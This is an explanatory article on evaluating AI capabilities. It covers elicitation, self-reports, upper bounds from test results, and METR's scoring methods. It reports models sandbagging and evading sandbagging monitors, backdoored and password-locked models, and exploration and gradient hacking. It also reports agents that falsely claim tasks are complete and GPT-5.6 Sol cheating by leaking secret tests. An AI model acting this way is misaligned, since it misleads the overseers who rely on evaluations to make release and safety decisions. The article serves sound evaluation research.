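# Measuring what an AI system can do with standardised tests and its own reports

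## What a test score and a self-report each measure

Capability evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. They answer written requests and, with the right software, can also run code, browse the web and carry out long tasks. Developers and governments use the results to decide whether to release a system, to whom, and with what safeguards. Those decisions depend on what a skilled or hostile user could get the system to do, but a test records only what it did under one set-up. Researchers have therefore looked for a second source of evidence, and an obvious one is to ask the system about itself.

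Developers acknowledge the problem in their own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' plans for handling dangerous capabilities, quotes one framework under which evaluations include "concerted efforts at capability elicitation". Those efforts include training the model further on the ability being tested and connecting it to the tools that raise its performance most. The framework also ties the effort to the resources an attacker would have.

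### Capability, performance and propensity

A system's capability is what it can do under some feasible condition, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. Its displayed performance is its score in one particular test set-up. The distinction goes back to Noam Chomsky's work in linguistics in the 1960s, and *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) restates it for language models. The paper defines performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or fail from anxiety despite knowing the material. For a decision about releasing a system, "feasible" is a better word than "ideal", because an ability that nobody could ever bring out can't cause harm or benefit.

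In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose a more exact criterion: a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put the verb in quotation marks because they do not assume that a model is an agent. Success must be reliable because a program that prints random words will eventually print the correct answer to any question, but nobody would say it knew anything.

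*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email but almost never write one. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) warns that many propensity tests fail to separate propensity from capability or refusal when the test situations differ in difficulty. Propensity can also affect capability scores, since a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge may reflect only a tendency to decline.

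Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring displayed performance up to capability. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government body that tests AI models, lists the common techniques:

- prompts that encourage the model to plan or to split the task into parts
- tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet
- several candidate answers, from which the evaluator or the software picks the best
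- a scaffold, which is software around the model that guides it through repeated attempts
- several copies of the model that criticise one another's work

The list also includes fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The institute says research indicates that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

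The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a system displays and the best that anyone later obtains from it. If a model solves 30 of 100 tasks from a bare prompt and later solves 55 with tools, the gap is 25 points. Evaluators can only measure the gap afterwards, and even the later score may understate what the system can do. For this reason, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of offensive AI, treats a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim that omits the elicitation conditions is only a claim about the configuration tested.

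### Why success and failure carry different weight

If a model repeatedly does something, it can do it, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the hypothesis that a model can produce a certain output under some procedure with the hypothesis that it cannot under any. If ε is the chance that the test registers a success from a model without the ability, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1/ε, which is 50 when ε is 2 per cent. When even a capable model rarely produces the output, a failure multiplies those odds by a number close to 1, so it should hardly change our belief. A failure is informative, however, if a capable model would nearly always succeed under the given set-up.

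A system can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with a man called Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have seen these vases before and memorised their labels. He may be sorting worn vases from well-kept ones, in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. Or he may be guessing and getting lucky. In their example for language models, a user tells the model to print 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the right answer without doing the addition. A model can also cheat, for example by finding the answer key. An evaluator can address most of these doubts by using new items, items on which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, and a larger number of items.

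Failures are harder to interpret because they have many possible causes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that a single failed item may come from an unstable generation, ambiguous wording or an error in the program that reads off the answer. A study's design can also produce failures. Millière and Rathkopf describe a comparison in which people outperformed language models on sentences with nested clauses, after receiving instructions, training and feedback that the models did not get. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

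The main causes of a low score are these:

- Faulty set-up: a tool crashes, the scoring program misreads a correct answer, or the model lacks a tool that the task needs.
- Refusal: the model declines, usually because its training discourages requests of that kind.
- Misread instructions: the wording allows two readings and the model follows the one that earns no marks.
- Low effort: the model stops early or submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unspent.
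- Sandbagging: the model conceals an ability by underperforming on the test.
- Missing trigger: the ability appears only when some feature of the input or setting is present, and the test does not contain it.
- Real limit: the model cannot do the task under any feasible condition.

A low score can come from a real lack of capability, a fixable failure, sandbagging or a missing trigger, and an evaluator who sees only the score cannot tell which. Reading the transcripts helps, since some failures disappear after a small repair and others do not. It helps least with sandbagging, where the model's behaviour works against the measurement. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) warns that if models can underperform strategically, regulation based on evaluations may systematically underestimate their capabilities. Missing triggers have been shown in real models. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With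 Password-Locked Models* (2024) reports on models deliberately trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password, so an evaluator without the password sees a weak model.

Some failures are hard to assign to a single cause. Language models became known for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether such models have minds, attributes the error to how they take in text. The word may arrive as the chunks "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to the letters. The paper likens this to a limit of perception rather than of thought. The model alone is still limited for someone who needs letters counted, but adding a tool that splits words into letters removes that limit. A claim about capability therefore has to specify which system it describes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn,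 van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case from the cooperative card game Hanabi, where added steps of explicit reasoning and checking turned failed coordination into reasonable play.

### Kinds of self-report

A self-report is a statement a system makes, when asked, about its own abilities, behaviour or effort. It is very easy to obtain, but its usefulness depends on what the evaluator asks for and whether there is anything to check the answer against.

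The loosest form of self-report is a general description of abilities, such as "I can write Python but I cannot open web pages." No single task confirms or refutes it, and a model could produce it from what people have written about AI systems in general. A false description can also cause a model to fail, for example when it declines a research task because it claims language models have no internet access, even though it has a working browser.

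A forecast made before the attempt is much easier to check, because it is a probability of success on a particular task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for such a probability on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks and separately had them attempt the tasks. Some of the models normally reason in hidden text before they answer. The researchers set the reasoning budget for these models to zero, since a model could otherwise solve the task in the hidden text before giving its forecast.

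Confidence after the fact is a model's estimate of the probability that an answer it has already given is correct. It draws on more information than a forecast but is not necessarily trustworthy. In the research that van Duijn and colleagues review, models that put their confidence into words are mostly overconfident, and the figure a model states measures something different from the probabilities it assigns internally to its words. Van Duijn and colleagues also cite AI agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the computer showed they were not.

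A model's admission that it held back is the self-report most directly relevant to sandbagging, and the hardest to check. It is a claim about what caused a score, and models' claims about causes have often been unreliable. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted hints to the answers in the prompts. The models used the hints but acknowledged doing so in only a minority of their written reasoning. A model that conceals an ability in a test may also conceal it when interviewed afterwards, and a leading question may cause a model that did its best to say it held back. A higher score from the same model under other conditions is stronger evidence of sandbagging than anything the model says.

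### Reading a score and a claim together

With the test result reduced to success or failure and the self-report to a claim or a denial, there are four combinations.

| | System claims the ability | System denies the ability |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds on the test** | Suggests that the ability is real and the claim correct. Leaves open memorised answers, shortcuts, and whether the system would have claimed the ability anyway. | Suggests that the ability is real and the denial wrong. Leaves open luck, an outdated self-description, a trained habit of modesty, or concealment. |
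| **Fails on the test** | Suggests overconfidence, or a set-up that suppresses a real ability. Leaves open which of the two it is until someone tries better elicitation. | Suggests a real limit. Leaves open refusal, a missing trigger unknown to the system, or sandbagging with a matching denial. |

If a system denies that it can do a task but succeeds at it in a sound test, the success still counts, and the denial is what needs explaining. If it claims that it can do the task but fails, the failure also counts, but the claim gives the evaluator a reason to check the tools and the scoring before concluding that the system lacks the ability.

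The combination most likely to mislead is a model failing a test and also denying that it has the ability, because the two results seem to confirm each other but may not be independent. Training that teaches a model to refuse questions about explosives, for example, can also teach it to say that it knows nothing about them, and a model that deliberately underperforms has a strong reason to keep its statements consistent with its score. In such cases the denial adds little to the evidence from the failure. If a model instead claims every ability it is asked about, its claim to a particular ability is not evidence that it has it. Researchers can measure whether a system's claims vary with its results, provided the claims are numbers.

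### Overconfidence and discriminating power

Overconfidence is the mean forecast success rate minus the actual success rate. Discriminating power is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. Statisticians call it AUROC, for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A value of 1 means every solved task had a higher forecast than every failed one, and guessing would give 0.5.

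Suppose a model makes forecasts for ten tasks and then attempts them.

| Forecast | Tasks | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 70% | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The mean forecast is 80 per cent and the model solves half the tasks, so its overconfidence is 30 percentage points. The AUROC compares each of the five solved tasks with each of the five failed ones, which makes 25 pairs. In 16 pairs, the solved task had a forecast of 90 per cent and the failed one 70, and each of these pairs counts as 1. In 8 pairs the forecasts are equal, and each counts as a half. In the last pair the failed task had the higher forecast, so it counts as 0. The total is 16 + 4 = 20, and the AUROC is 20/25 = 0.8, so the model ranks the tasks well even though it greatly overestimates its chances of solving them.

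Overconfidence and AUROC can change independently. Subtracting 30 points from every forecast removes the overconfidence but leaves the AUROC at 0.8, because the order stays the same. The adjusted forecasts are still inaccurate, because the model solves 80 per cent of the tasks it now rates at 60 per cent and 20 per cent of those it rates at 40. A model that answered "50 per cent" for every task would also show no overconfidence here, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its forecasts would not help distinguish one task from another. For an evaluator with limited time for elicitation, the ranking is more useful. In the example, the one failed task with an original forecast of 90 per cent is the natural place to look for a broken tool or a misread instruction.

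Models often rank tasks fairly well by their chance of success while overestimating that chance. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested was overconfident and that most ranked tasks better than chance. They caution that the confidence a model states may not be the confidence that guides its actions. To check, they offered the models paid contracts with a penalty for failure, and stated confidence strongly predicted which contracts the models accepted.

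## When a test result sets a limit on what a system can do

Developers often cite a low score as evidence that a model is safe to release. That conclusion requires several premises beyond a result such as "solved 3 of 40 tasks". *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, published on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research on 22 January 2025, sets out these premises. It defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound that particular models will not exceed on some measure of harm in a particular deployment.

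### From a score to an upper bound

Redwood divides the work into four steps. Its example is an experiment on coding models that might insert backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program.

1. Specify a measure of risk. In the example it is proportional to the number of backdoors a model inserts over the whole deployment.
2. Build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it. The researchers wrote programming problems in which the model tries to insert a backdoor despite safeguards such as monitoring.
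3. Elicit the ability. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, prompted the models to carry out promising attacks.
4. Extrapolate. The researchers used statistics and game theory to make a conservative estimate of the number of backdoors in real use.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step. The test result is a limit only if the system will never do better in deployment than it did on the test, and it could do better in two different ways.

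Users may get more out of a model than its testers did. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that this has happened with many models, sometimes long after release. Redwood calls the safeguard "human-bounding elicitation", in which a red team stands in for users who might build a scaffold around the model or fine-tune it for a dangerous purpose. The red team needs enough labour and skill to represent those users. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, probably outnumbers the lone terrorists it represents, and its members are probably more skilled. But no team can represent the whole machine-learning research community, so the bound holds only until methods improve. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the test as methods improve and restrict access if the result gets worse, but it cannot recall the model's weights, the numbers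 that make it up, once it has published them.

The model may also behave differently in deployment because inputs there unlock an ability that the test inputs did not. A more skilled red team does not solve this problem by itself, because it may not have the inputs that matter. Redwood calls the safeguard "generalization-bounding elicitation". The developer builds a version of the model that performs at least as dangerously as the real one might in use, and measures that version instead. Redwood describes two ways to do this, one through prompting and one through fine-tuning.

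### Prompting a model that does not refuse

The easier route uses a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing. One such version can be used for many tests. To treat its score as a limit, the developer has to defend three claims: that it has listed the plausible reasons the model might underperform, that helpful-only training has removed most of them, and that the rest are unlikely to be present. Redwood's list includes sandbagging, a leftover aversion to harmful tasks, and imitation of people. For example, a model told to fool a detector that reads its internal activity might write what a person would write in reply, instead of working out how to fool the detector.

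Helpful-only training removes a cause of underperformance only if that cause shows up during the training. An aversion to harm probably affects many kinds of request, so including a few dangerous tasks in the training should expose it and train it away. But a model could sandbag by holding back only on the handful of tests that determine whether it is released. It would do its best everywhere else, so the training would have nothing to correct. The developer therefore needs separate evidence that the model isn't sandbagging.

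In July 2026, Anthropic used a helpful-only model in this way to assess whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused, and the helpful-only version performed well below the level an autonomous campaign would need. Refusal is therefore unlikely to explain the low result, but other evidence would be needed to rule out targeted sandbagging and weak prompting.

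### Fine-tuning on the tested skill

The other method is to train the model on the dangerous task itself, using separate examples for training and testing. This takes more resources, but Hofstätter and colleagues found that on a coding task it was the only method that recovered an ability they had deliberately hidden.

The argument for this route depends on two conditions. First, a model that would underperform on the test tasks must also underperform on the training tasks, because training can't correct behaviour that never occurs during it. Second, training must remove the underperformance. This happens only if underperforming earns the model less reward or a higher loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and the training process finds the better behaviour.

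When the training and test tasks are both large random samples from one pool, a model that underperforms on some tasks should do so in both sets. There are usually too few dangerous tasks for this. Redwood gives the example of ten dangerous tasks, split at random into five for training and five for testing, and a model that holds back only on the task of colluding with another system. That task has a 50% chance of being in the test set, in which case the behaviour never occurs during training, however often the five training tasks are run.

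Sometimes developers deliberately train a model on tasks that differ from the test, because otherwise they might teach it a skill and mistake it for one the model already had. For example, they may want to know whether a model can evade safety testing by misbehaving only when "2024" appears in its prompt. Redwood thinks that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could learn this from direct training, so success after such training would be little evidence that the model could do it before. Using different tasks avoids this mistake, but it also allows a model to do its best in training and hold back on the test.

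Training on human demonstrations differs from the test in a less obvious way. In training, the model predicts the next word of an answer that somebody else wrote, while in the test it continues its own answer. A model that can recognise its own writing could therefore imitate people faithfully in training and still underperform in the test. Redwood relays a suggestion from the researcher Fabien Roger to splice human passages into the model's answers at irregular points, so that the model can't predict whose words come next. A developer can also watch for a growing gap between how well the model predicts good answers and how well it writes them.

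Even when the model underperforms in training, the training may not penalise it. Graders who can't distinguish the model's best work from its second-best will reward both, and a demonstrator who is worse at the task than the model will teach the model to do worse. People can partly make up for this by spending a week judging or demonstrating something that takes the model five minutes. But a model that is weaker than people overall may still be better at particular tasks, such as recalling who is behind an anonymous account, and its best method may not be one that people would use. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training an agent to work as the experts do could lower its score, and the evaluator might then report that lower score as the agent's limit.

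There is a good argument that training removes sandbagging once the training signal correctly rewards good performance. To sandbag, a model needs an extra step of reasoning, something like "this is a test, so I should do badly". Removing that step is a simple change, and Redwood compares it to training a model to stop refusing requests, which takes very few examples. *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that a model has considerable control over its output, but the algorithm that adjusts its weights does not work through the model's reasoning.

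Redwood lists several ways in which training could still fail to bring out a model's abilities. Demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few of them. If a model holds back on one task in a thousand, its average loss hardly changes and training has little to correct, even though that task may be the dangerous one. Some future models may also learn over weeks of use in ways that weight training cannot reproduce, so training could not bring out the abilities they gain this way.

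### Hubinger's assumptions

Evan Hubinger's essay *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) covers much of the same ground but assigns each method one key assumption.

| Method | What the model must not be doing |
|---|---|
| Testing without training on the task | Gaming the evaluation, by choosing answers that mislead the evaluator |
| Reinforcement learning on the task, which rewards successful attempts | Exploration hacking, by never making the attempt that would succeed |
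| Supervised fine-tuning on a random sample of the same tasks | Gradient hacking, by influencing how training changes its weights |

Hubinger considers testing without training unreliable for advanced systems, because the model faces no penalty for a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning is better, and it suits tasks that people can grade but not demonstrate, although it can only reward what the model tries. His example is a model that can rent cloud servers and train other models on them. If it never does so during training, there is no success to reward, and the evaluator may conclude that it lacks the ability. He suggests starting with supervised training on weak human examples, so that reinforcement learning has some successes to reward. Redwood adds that people can suggest a strategy and check whether the model follows it.

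Gradient hacking is more speculative. For instance, a model might commit to failing badly whenever it notices that its goal has changed, so that training steers away from changing the goal. Hubinger expects this to be so difficult that evaluators can probably trust supervised fine-tuning until models are well into the superhuman range, except for models that can record their commitments in a database or edit their own weights. He thinks tests of alignment will need a fourth category of evaluation, based on understanding a model's internals, but he doesn't state its key assumption and puts question marks in its place.

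Redwood has less confidence in supervised fine-tuning and worries about "more boring failures", such as too few demonstrations or demonstrations of an inferior method. For present systems, these failures look more pressing than gradient hacking. Training can fall short of a model's best performance even when the model isn't strategically resisting it, so these failures could still occur even if gradient hacking were proved impossible.

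### Indirect evidence against sandbagging

A developer may not need to fine-tune for every dangerous skill if it can show that sandbagging is unlikely. Redwood proposes three kinds of evidence for this: the model cannot devise a sandbagging strategy, its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and its pattern of successes and failures looks normal.

The post is out of date on the first of these. Its author wrote in January 2025 that models seemed barely able to reason in this way and probably couldn't do so reliably, but noted that nobody had investigated the question rigorously. There were already some signs of the ability. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on scheming by AI systems, describes an experiment in which a model had the goal of advancing mathematics and read that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The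 model did worse than it did without that notice, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

Later tests measured whether models could hide what they were doing. In a pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) describes asking Claude Opus 4 to do deliberately poor machine-learning research without a weaker model noticing. Opus 4's work was generally either bad often enough to be obvious or good enough to be adequate, though Anthropic was not highly confident that it had brought out the model's full ability. A year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reported that the model can deliberately underperform, or sandbag, in evaluations without detection when testers push it to. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it evades even monitors designed to catch sandbagging. The newsletter Transformer quotes the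 card as saying that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

Those tests show what Astra can do when instructed, but they don't measure how often it does so without instruction. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so the problem is probably limited to sandbagging that needs little written reasoning. Models may also sandbag without an explicit instruction. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that cues about the consequences of an evaluation can make models underperform even when they haven't been trained to deceive, and that prompts optimised for this effect on simple arithmetic also work on complex reasoning. Because a model like Astra is able to sandbag, its developer has to argue that it isn't inclined to, which is harder to test than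 whether it can.

Scaling trends provide another check for sandbagging. If each new model improves steadily and one falls below the curve, the drop needs an explanation, and a sandbagging model might struggle to choose its errors so that the curve stayed smooth. Anthropic used this argument for Opus 4, which fitted a history of slowly improving but limited reliability. That conclusion would be wrong only if models had quickly gone from being truly unreliable to being highly reliable and both able and inclined to hide it.

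This argument is weaker where progress is normally irregular, and it depends on models being bad at controlling how many errors they make. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of that skill. Researchers measured models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, then told them to score at particular accuracy levels. Models with stronger reasoning and instruction-following were more susceptible to sandbagging. Hitting a stated target is easier than continuing a trend nobody has mentioned, but the result suggests that smooth curves will become weaker evidence against sandbagging as models improve.

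A model with a normal profile does better on easy items than on hard ones. Crude sandbagging disrupts this pattern and may leave other traces. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that the small model Llama-3-8B, when told to sandbag on multiple-choice questions, chose option E or F in 58 per cent of its answers. The paper also cites earlier evidence that frontier models can underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities while their general scores remain normal, so a normal overall profile doesn't rule out selective sandbagging.

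Redwood argues that if a model sandbags on a few tasks, the dip in performance will be conspicuous, and if it sandbags on many, the developer's ordinary efforts to improve it will tend to train the habit away. This is persuasive for programming, where developers know roughly what to expect and work hard to raise performance. It is much weaker for an ability such as manipulating one's own internal activity to fool a detector, because nobody knows what a normal score would be. Anthropic also argues that Opus 4 would gain little from sandbagging, since an unreliable model gets less use. This argument is similarly limited, because it applies to general reliability and not to a narrow test on which a low score makes release easier.

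Experience after release can add to this evidence, though too late to inform the original decision to release. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's later risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but called several supporting claims weak. Its confidence was based partly on weeks of public use without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of capability.

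### What 300 failures can establish

Sampling limits the conclusion even if the model is trying its hardest. Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task in 300 independent trials and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If a system fails all 300 trials of a task, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate is below about 1 per cent under the conditions of the test. At any higher rate, 300 straight failures would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. For n trials without a success, the limit is about 3/n, so establishing a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials.

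Whether 1 per cent is low enough depends on how many attempts people will make. A user who tried 100 times at that rate would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The 1 per cent limit also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the model nearly always gets the same result when it repeats a task, they provide little more evidence about new tasks than 30 trials would. The limit then rises to about 10 per cent. In the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, one participant thinks that probabilistic limits on a model's behaviour, such as a 95 per cent upper bound, are achievable but strict guarantees are not.

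The calculation does not limit how often a model succeeds when the prompt contains a trigger that was absent from the trials. A model might always succeed when a certain phrase is in the prompt and never succeed otherwise. If the phrase occurs in one in 100,000 ordinary prompts and the evaluator samples 300 of them, the chance that any contains it is about 0.3 per cent. The evaluator will almost certainly see 300 failures and correctly conclude that the average success rate is below 1 per cent, but a user who knows the phrase can succeed every time by including it.

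Some triggers are impossible for an evaluator to produce. Hubinger cites an example from the researcher Paul Christiano based on RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. A model could behave harmlessly until its input contained the two factors. It could check them by multiplying them once, but an evaluator who didn't know the factors couldn't include them in a test of any size.

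Fine-tuning may get around this, because it changes the model instead of requiring the evaluator to find the right input. Redwood suggests that if only a few cues distinguish the test from deployment, a small amount of training might make the model respond as though those cues were present, even if the evaluator doesn't know what they are. It offers this as a plausible guess about how training works.

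## How scores of released systems change with the way they are tested

Nobody knows the highest score a released model could reach, so evaluators can't check a measured score against it. They can, however, change the test set-up and see how much the score changes. A large change means the first score depended heavily on the set-up, while a small one may mean that the model is already close to its best score or that all the set-ups share a fault.

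### Sorting failures by how easy they are to fix

In 2024, METR published guidelines for producing a score that reflects what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all that work first. The evaluator carries out some basic elicitation, studies the remaining failures and judges which of them somebody else could easily fix.

The evaluator splits the tasks into a development set for experiments and a test set for the final score. The evaluator then gives the model the best available scaffold, with at least a command line, room to reason step by step, and a way to handle tasks too long for its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Next, the evaluator runs the model on the development set, works out why it failed, and sorts the failures into three types.

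| Type of failure | Examples | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a small fix removes it and works on nearly all tasks | The software cuts off part of the instructions; the model waits for a person to confirm a step; it doesn't know the date | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix exists | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept; it struggles to use information from earlier in the task | Leave it as a failure, after a serious attempt to fix it on the development set |
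| Trade-off: an easy fix for this task may do harm on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget; it does sums in its head when it could write code | Treat it as spurious, or try a general fix on the development set and accept what remains |

An evaluator may credit a model with a task it didn't finish. This makes sense for risk assessment, because a truncated instruction or a refusal won't stop a determined user for long.

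To separate spurious failures from real ones, METR asks whether an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could spot and correct the mistake, and whether the mistake recurs in the same direction. A little training could correct a model that always underestimates how hard tasks are, but METR counts it as a real weakness if a model sometimes overestimates its budget and sometimes underestimates it.

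The evaluator stops working on the development set once no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing. The guidelines are part of a wider protocol, also by METR, which considers this work sufficient if another team could not quickly and predictably raise the score. Ideally, another team later tries to do so.

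The guidelines also list warning signs for the evaluator to record. Widely varying scores on the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may mean that the instructions are ambiguous or the software sometimes crashes. Poor results on easy tasks suggest weak elicitation. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the fixes work only on the tasks they were made for. If the total falls after the evaluator excludes or repeats some runs, METR treats that as evidence of gaming, since a developer may want a low score.

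METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It said it had not yet run a full evaluation by these rules and had no experimental evidence that the three types of failure are natural groups or respond to fixes as expected.

METR's practice of repairing failures on the test set is defensible because it makes only fixes that would help on nearly any task. Rewriting a prompt to suit one test question would raise the score without showing how the model will do on the next question. Even METR's limited repairs may look like a breach of normal scientific practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of governments that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, warns evaluators never to adjust their methods on the items they use for the final result. It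 recommends three separate sets: two to five items to explore by hand, 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score.

The network refers evaluators to the UK AI Security Institute's protocol for details of the three-way split. The protocol is a checklist in which researchers choose a baseline, run a pilot study, prevent test material from leaking into the tuning, and report both the techniques that worked and those that failed. They also consider how much skill and computing power different attackers would have. The institute still treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms.

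Elicitation takes time, so evaluators limit how much they do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the institute published before changing its name in February 2025, describes its process. Automated tests come first and take a few days. Worrying results lead to one or two weeks of manual elicitation and then, if necessary, several weeks of work with outside experts. The weakness is that the quick tests, which determine whether the thorough ones happen, have the poorest elicitation. The institute listed false negatives at this stage as an open question, and said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out what a motivated attacker could.

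In more recent work, METR uses its own standard scaffolds. The simplest, ReAct, lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. In a comparison published in February, METR (2026) tested whether models do better in their developers' coding products, Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's. Neither product beat METR's defaults in time-horizon tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The 2024 protocol called for this kind of check, and the result gives some assurance that METR's scores for those two models weren't low because of a poor scaffold.

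### Where the figure of five to twenty times comes from

The AI Security Institute's claim that elicitation can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute appears to come from a study from the time of GPT-4. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts the improvement from each technique into a "compute-equivalent gain", so that techniques tested on different benchmarks can be compared. The gain is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model with the technique, and C′ is the training compute that a model without it would need to reach the same score.

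One example comes from school mathematics problems. A model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a version of the model trained to judge solutions picked the best. This method did better than a model with 175 billion parameters that answered without such a judge. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold. Training the judge took about 0.05 per cent of the original training compute, but answering a question took about 200 times as much compute as before.

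Most of the techniques surveyed in the study gave gains equivalent to more than 5 times as much compute, and some gave gains equivalent to more than 20 times as much. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, summarised this as some techniques offering gains equivalent to "5 to 20x more compute". The institute's wording is close to that summary. This wording makes the two figures look like the ends of a range, although they were thresholds that many techniques exceeded.

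The individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results, whose authors may have chosen benchmarks on which their techniques did well. The gains also depend heavily on the task. Training models to follow instructions gave a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction-following and no gain on many other language tests. A very high figure can mean only that extra training compute does little for that benchmark.

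The baseline has also changed. Asking a model to reason step by step counted as an added technique in 2023, with a gain above 9 on many benchmarks, but many current models reason this way by default. The study is good evidence that cheap changes after training can greatly improve a model's performance, but an evaluator can't use it to work out how much to add to a score in 2026.

### One model with three time horizons

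METR's main measure of how well models work unaided is the 50 per cent time horizon. METR estimates how long each of a set of software tasks takes a skilled person, then calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon refers to human working time, not to how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours.

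In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with ReAct. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

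The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

A score that counts cheating as failure measures how often the model solves tasks within the rules. It may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the model passes by any means, which can include finding a hole in the test environment. That skill is important for computer security, but it is not the one the task was meant to test.

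If a model cheats mostly when honest work is going badly, leaving out the attempts in which it cheated removes mostly attempts it would have failed, which makes its time horizon look too long. Here, leaving them out also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval for the horizon was 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

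A few long tasks have so much influence on the estimate because models now succeed at most of the others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a suite of over 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that the latest models failed at relatively few of them. With so few failures, reclassifying some attempts at long tasks can change the estimate greatly. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could still give an estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

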